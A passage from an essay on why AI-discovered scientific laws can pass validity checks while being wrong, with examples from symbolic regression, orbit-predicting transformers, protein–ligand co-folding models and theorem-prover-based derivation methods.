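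The table compares it with the true law and with the logistic curve 0.446A(1.173 − A), another curve that passes the same tests.

| A | True rate | PG-SR | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| 1.173 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.212 | −0.215 | −0.219 |
| 2 | −0.618 | −0.699 | −0.738 |
| 3 | −1.64 | −3.02 | −2.44 |
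| 5 | −4.7 | −57 | −8.5 |

At high concentrations the true loss grows with the square of A, while PG-SR's grows exponentially. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's structure is very different from the true one, but say it reproduces the behaviour near equilibrium. Its extrapolation NMSE was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which would be impossible if the test data included many concentrations near 0.5 or 2, so the extrapolation data must have stayed close to the equilibrium.

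### Why many laws pass the same tests

We can make more formulas like this one by multiplying the true law f by any smooth function m that is positive everywhere and equals 1 at the equilibrium. The product m·f has the same equilibrium and the same sign as f everywhere, and it is zero at A = 0. Its slope is m′f + mf′, which equals f′ at the equilibrium because f = 0 and m = 1 there. So every such product has the right equilibrium, slope and stability, and there are infinitely many choices of m. PG-SR's formula corresponds to an m of about 7.7 at A = 0.1 and 1.8 at A = 3.

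Any short list of a law's consequences has the same limitation, because other formulas usually satisfy it too. Passing the tests shows only that a formula is consistent with what the tests cover. Data narrow the choice further, but only at the concentrations measured.

### Two oscillators

PG-SR did recover the law of Oscillator 2. The search produced a formula with ten terms, and fitting the constants reduced six of them to zero. The other four are exactly the terms of the true law:

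a = 0.3 sin(t) − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·exp(0.5x)

Each fitted constant is within 0.01% of its true value. Yet this correct law, like Oscillator 1's, breaks the prior that damping opposes velocity. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.5, the two velocity-dependent terms add up to +0.19, so a checker that enforced the prior at every point would have rejected the correct law.

For Oscillator 1, the paper gives two formulas. The full one contains sin(x), sin(2x), x³ and x⁵, while the true law has sin(x), x³ and x·cos(x). The simplified one drops the terms with small constants:

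a ≈ −0.0954 sin(x) + 0.0810x³ − 0.5xv − 0.5v³

The terms that depend on velocity are right in both. To compare the rest, we can expand each formula in powers of x:

| Power of x | True law | Full formula | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.2000 | −0.2000 | −0.0954 |
| x³ | 0.1667 | 0.1666 | 0.0969 |
| x⁵ | −0.0350 | −0.0350 | −0.0008 |

The full formula uses different terms from the true law but gives almost the same values near zero. The two still differ by less than 0.01 at x = 2, but at x = 5 the full formula gives an acceleration at rest of −53, while the true law gives −27.

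The simplified formula is much worse. It lacks the x·cos(x) term, and its sin(x) and x³ terms have the wrong signs, although Xiao and colleagues write that it identifies all the key structures and that its coefficients differ slightly from the true values. The force that pulls the oscillator back is less than half as strong as it should be, so small swings take about 20 units of time instead of 14. Beyond x = 1, the force pushes outwards.

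This matters even for the recorded motion, which turns back at about x = 1.1. From the same start, the simplified formula takes the oscillator past x = 1 at a velocity of about 0.24 and then accelerates it without limit, which breaks the prior that trajectories stay bounded. The very low error the paper reports for this task can only have come from the full formula. A formula that is simplified after being checked needs to be checked again.

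### An *E. coli* formula with two peaks

PG-SR's formula for *E. coli* growth breaks a prior even in its full form. Its temperature factor is

exp(−(T − 37)²/14.5) · exp(−(T − 37)/2.72) · (1 + max(T − 35, 0)/4.06)

The priors require growth to peak at a single temperature. This factor peaks at 34.3 °C, then falls by 3% until 35 °C, where the last bracket starts to increase. It then rises to a second, higher peak at 35.8 °C. A test with a tolerance of a few per cent, or one that used only scattered data points, would miss the dip.

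The pH factor is (1 − |pH − 7|/6.42)^6.5. Below pH 0.58 and above pH 13.42, the base is negative, and numerical software typically returns NaN when raising a negative number to a fractional power. The printed checker rejects growth in these extreme conditions, but its comparison lets NaN through.

These faults are small compared with the formula's good predictions, and its extrapolation error was far lower than that of the formula found when PG-SR discarded every violator. But they show that passing the checker can guarantee less than the written priors suggest.

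### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict forces and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different force law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search itself was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

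Vafa and colleagues connect this to model multiplicity, the fact that very different models can predict equally well. For example, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law both give the positions of a planet, but only the force law applies to a rocket or a falling stone.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of its internal codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

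They replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped errors from building up over a long prediction. The network then predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions. It developed an internal representation of the force only when they also limited its input to the most recent positions. This restriction reflects a general feature of Newtonian mechanics, in which the next position depends only on the present state.

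A test of the predicted orbits could not have distinguished the ellipse-fitting network from the force-based one. Restricting how the model could reach its answer led it to use forces instead of fitting ellipses, but the researchers knew which restriction to try because they already knew Newton's law.

### Molecules that stay in a ruined binding site

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the joint structure of a protein and the smaller molecules attached to it, called ligands. Developers test the outputs for what *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) calls physical validity, checking for basic geometric errors such as overlapping atoms or ligands with impossible shapes. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, 43% of the Boltz-1 model's top predictions passed all the tests, compared with 97% for Boltz-1x,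 a version that steers its predictions towards valid geometry.

A structure can have valid geometry even if the ligand wouldn't bind. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins and ligands so that binding should weaken or stop. They tested four models and ran physics-based simulations to see what should happen.

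The clearest case involves ATP, a ligand whose negatively charged tail sits in a positively charged pocket of the protein CDK2. The researchers replaced the tail with one to three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. None of the altered ligands stayed bound in the simulations. All four models still placed the ligand in the pocket, although with three positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved it. The researchers saw no overlapping atoms or unrealistic shapes in any of these predictions, so a geometry check would not have rejected them.

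Their other tests are less clear-cut:

- **Contacts removed.** They replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest one. The models left ATP where it was, without obvious overlaps. But the simulations also kept it bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the unaltered protein, so this prediction is not clearly wrong.
- **Pocket filled.** They replaced the same amino acids with bulky ones. In the simulations ATP never stayed bound, yet the models still favoured the pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which a geometry check could catch.

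AlphaFold 3 behaved similarly on a larger collection of 285 complexes. Whichever way the researchers altered the binding site, more than half of the ligands the model had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the models look up related proteins, and a protein with a few changed amino acids still matches the same ones.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found that AlphaFold 3 usually predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins even after they made deliberately disruptive changes to 40% of the amino acids. The altered proteins had no measured structures, so they compared each prediction with the model's prediction from before the changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein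 Structure* (2026) uses measured structures and reports that, for mutations that strongly deform a protein, AlphaFold 3 predicted the deformation worse than a baseline taken from the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of the same protein.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, concludes that the newer Boltz-2 model has learned some physics as well as memorised examples. Hasyim developed a way to sample the rare structures that the model can generate, and found that it reproduced realistic changes of shape but favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data.

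### Adding more constraints

When a wrong equation passes the checks, the obvious response is to add a rule that excludes it. A check of units would exclude the reaction-rate formula. An exponent must be a pure number, but the formula raises A, a concentration, to the power A² with no constant to cancel the units. The true law passes this check because its constants can have whatever units make the equation consistent.

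A chemist who knew that the loss was a second-order reaction could also require it to grow in proportion to A² at high concentrations. It should grow by a factor of about 2.8 between A = 3 and A = 5, but in PG-SR's formula it grows by a factor of 19.

Both rules are easy to apply and worth having, but a false law can still pass both. For example, a multiplier m that is close to 1 at high concentrations and different from 1 at low ones would pass. Each new rule also requires more knowledge of the system and could reject the true law, as the damping prior would have done for Oscillator 2. And a missing rule is easiest to think of after seeing the wrong formula it should reject.

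### Deriving the formula from theory

A stricter approach is to require a proof that the formula follows from accepted theory. A formula with such a proof agrees with every consequence of the theory, so nobody has to guess which ones to test. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) describes such a system. The system uses symbolic regression to produce several formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover then tries to derive each formula from a list of axioms, or to find a case that satisfies the axioms but not the formula.

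Their main example is Kepler's third law, which relates the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and the distance d between them. Slightly condensed, the axioms are:

1. m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the centre of mass
2. d = d₁ + d₂
3. The gravitational force is Gm₁m₂/d².
4. The force needed to keep the second body circling at angular speed w is m₂d₂w², and the two forces are equal.
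5. p = 2π/w

The first two axioms give d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Putting this into the balance of forces gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, so

p = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)))

Data on the planets alone reveal little about how this law depends on mass, because the Sun is so much heavier than the planets. With time in years, distance in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and mass in multiples of the Sun's, the law becomes p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The formula p = √(d³), which ignores mass, is wrong by only 0.05% for Jupiter, the heaviest planet. But for two stars that each have the mass of the Sun, it gives a period 41% too long. The formula is positive, starts at zero and rises with distance, so it would pass the usual shape constraints, although the axioms rule it out immediately.

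None of the Kepler formulas that the search found could be derived from the axioms, although some came close. AI-Descartes therefore also measures how far a formula is from the one the axioms imply. It can do this across the full ranges of masses and distances in the data, including combinations that nobody has observed. This shows which candidate generalises best, even when none is exactly right.

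The system did find a proof for one of the adsorption formulas, the Langmuir isotherm, which follows from a balance between molecules arriving at empty sites and molecules leaving full ones. Its constants differ between materials, so the prover only had to show that suitable constants exist. Such a proof is a much stronger test than the shape constraints on the binding curve, because the balance leads to x/(1 + x) when the constants equal 1, and no choice of constants turns it into an exponential that levels off.

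Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, combine the two steps. AI-Hilbert looks for a polynomial law that is close both to the data and to the set of laws derivable from the axioms, and it returns the proof along with the law. The proof is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets. For example, the first step of the Kepler derivation is

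m₁(d − d₁ − d₂) + (m₁d₁ − m₂d₂) = m₁d − (m₁ + m₂)d₂

Both brackets on the left are zero by the axioms, so the right side must be zero too.

AI-Descartes assumes that the axioms are complete and free of contradictions, so the law already follows from them and the data mainly help to find it. AI-Hilbert relaxes this assumption. If some axioms contradict each other, it can select those that best explain the data. The journal version of the AI-Hilbert paper also examines how many noise-free data points are needed to make up for axioms removed from the Kepler problem.

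*Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes a later system, AI-Noether, which starts from a formula that the theory cannot explain and looks for axioms to add or change so that the formula becomes derivable. A suitable extra axiom can make almost any formula derivable (in the extreme case, the axiom is the formula itself), so the new axiom needs evidence of its own.

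These methods would have little theory to draw on for PG-SR's tasks. The benchmark's synthetic laws contain unusual terms, invented so that language models could not recite the laws from memory, and no theory implies those terms. There is no generally accepted formula for the aluminium data either. Derivation is most useful where scientists already have a good theory and want to know what it implies for a particular system.

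### Preferring numerically stable formulas

When there is no theory to derive a law from, the form of a formula may still help show whether it is spurious. *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces the Effective Information Criterion, which penalises formulas that greatly magnify the rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic. Many formulas from symbolic regression do this, but real physical equations usually don't. Adding the criterion to existing search methods helped them find more reliable formulas, and the results agreed better with experts' judgement of which formulas were interpretable.

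PG-SR's reaction-rate formula seems an obvious one to question. At A = 3, evaluating it involves computing 3⁹ = 19,683 as an intermediate step toward a factor of only 1.26. That step magnifies a small relative error in A about 29 times, although the later exponents shrink that error again.

For Oscillator 1, however, numerical stability favors the wrong formula. When the oscillator is at rest near zero, the true law adds 0.8x and −x to get −0.2x, which can magnify the relative rounding errors in the two terms up to nine times. The corresponding terms in PG-SR's full formula, −0.095x and −0.105x, have the same sign, so adding them does not magnify the errors. The true law here is artificial, so it does not contradict a pattern found in real physics, but it shows that stability is a statistical clue to which a particular law can be an exception.

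### Measuring where the candidates disagree

If several formulas pass every check, the most direct remedy is a new measurement where their predictions differ widely. Suppose a laboratory can measure the reaction rate with a standard deviation of 0.1. At A = 1.5, the true law and PG-SR's formula differ by about 0.003, so it would take nearly 4,000 readings to make that difference twice the standard error. At A = 3 they differ by 1.38, and a single reading would be enough to tell them apart. The same reading would also distinguish the logistic curve from both, since at A = 3 it lies about 0.6 from PG-SR's formula and 0.8 from the true law.

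Machines have been choosing which experiments to run for two decades. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied the functions of genes in yeast. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments, and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

The approach works well with a checker, which first removes the impossible formulas and leaves fewer predictions to compare. It also benefits from a search that returns a varied list of formulas that pass, because if the search returns only its best formula, the laboratory has no conflicting predictions to investigate.

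But an experiment can decide only between formulas that someone has proposed. If the true law is not among them, the reading at A = 3 may usefully rule out every candidate, or it may happen to favour a wrong one. Some measurements are also impractical. A high concentration may be unsafe, and nobody can change the mass of a planet.

### When a wrong mechanism is good enough

An engineer who runs a reactor between A = 0.8 and A = 1.5 has little reason to object to PG-SR's formula, because it differs from the true rate by at most about 0.003 in that range. For this purpose, the tower of powers is a compact way to store a curve, and a table of values would work just as well.

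Co-folding models are useful in the same way. Masters and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 places ligands with over 93% accuracy when the binding site is given, compared with about 60% for traditional physics-based docking. A chemist who needs a starting point may reasonably prefer the more accurate prediction, whatever produced it.

It is hard to know where the safe range ends. For the reactor, this range is an interval of concentrations, which an operator can monitor. A protein and its ligand have no such simple scale. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of all four models it compared depends on how similar a complex is to the training data. A user can also leave the safe range by changing the system itself. For example, a drug designer might ask what happens if a mutation alters the binding site, which is the kind of question Masters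 and colleagues put to the models. A model's accuracy on unaltered proteins is weak evidence that it will answer correctly.
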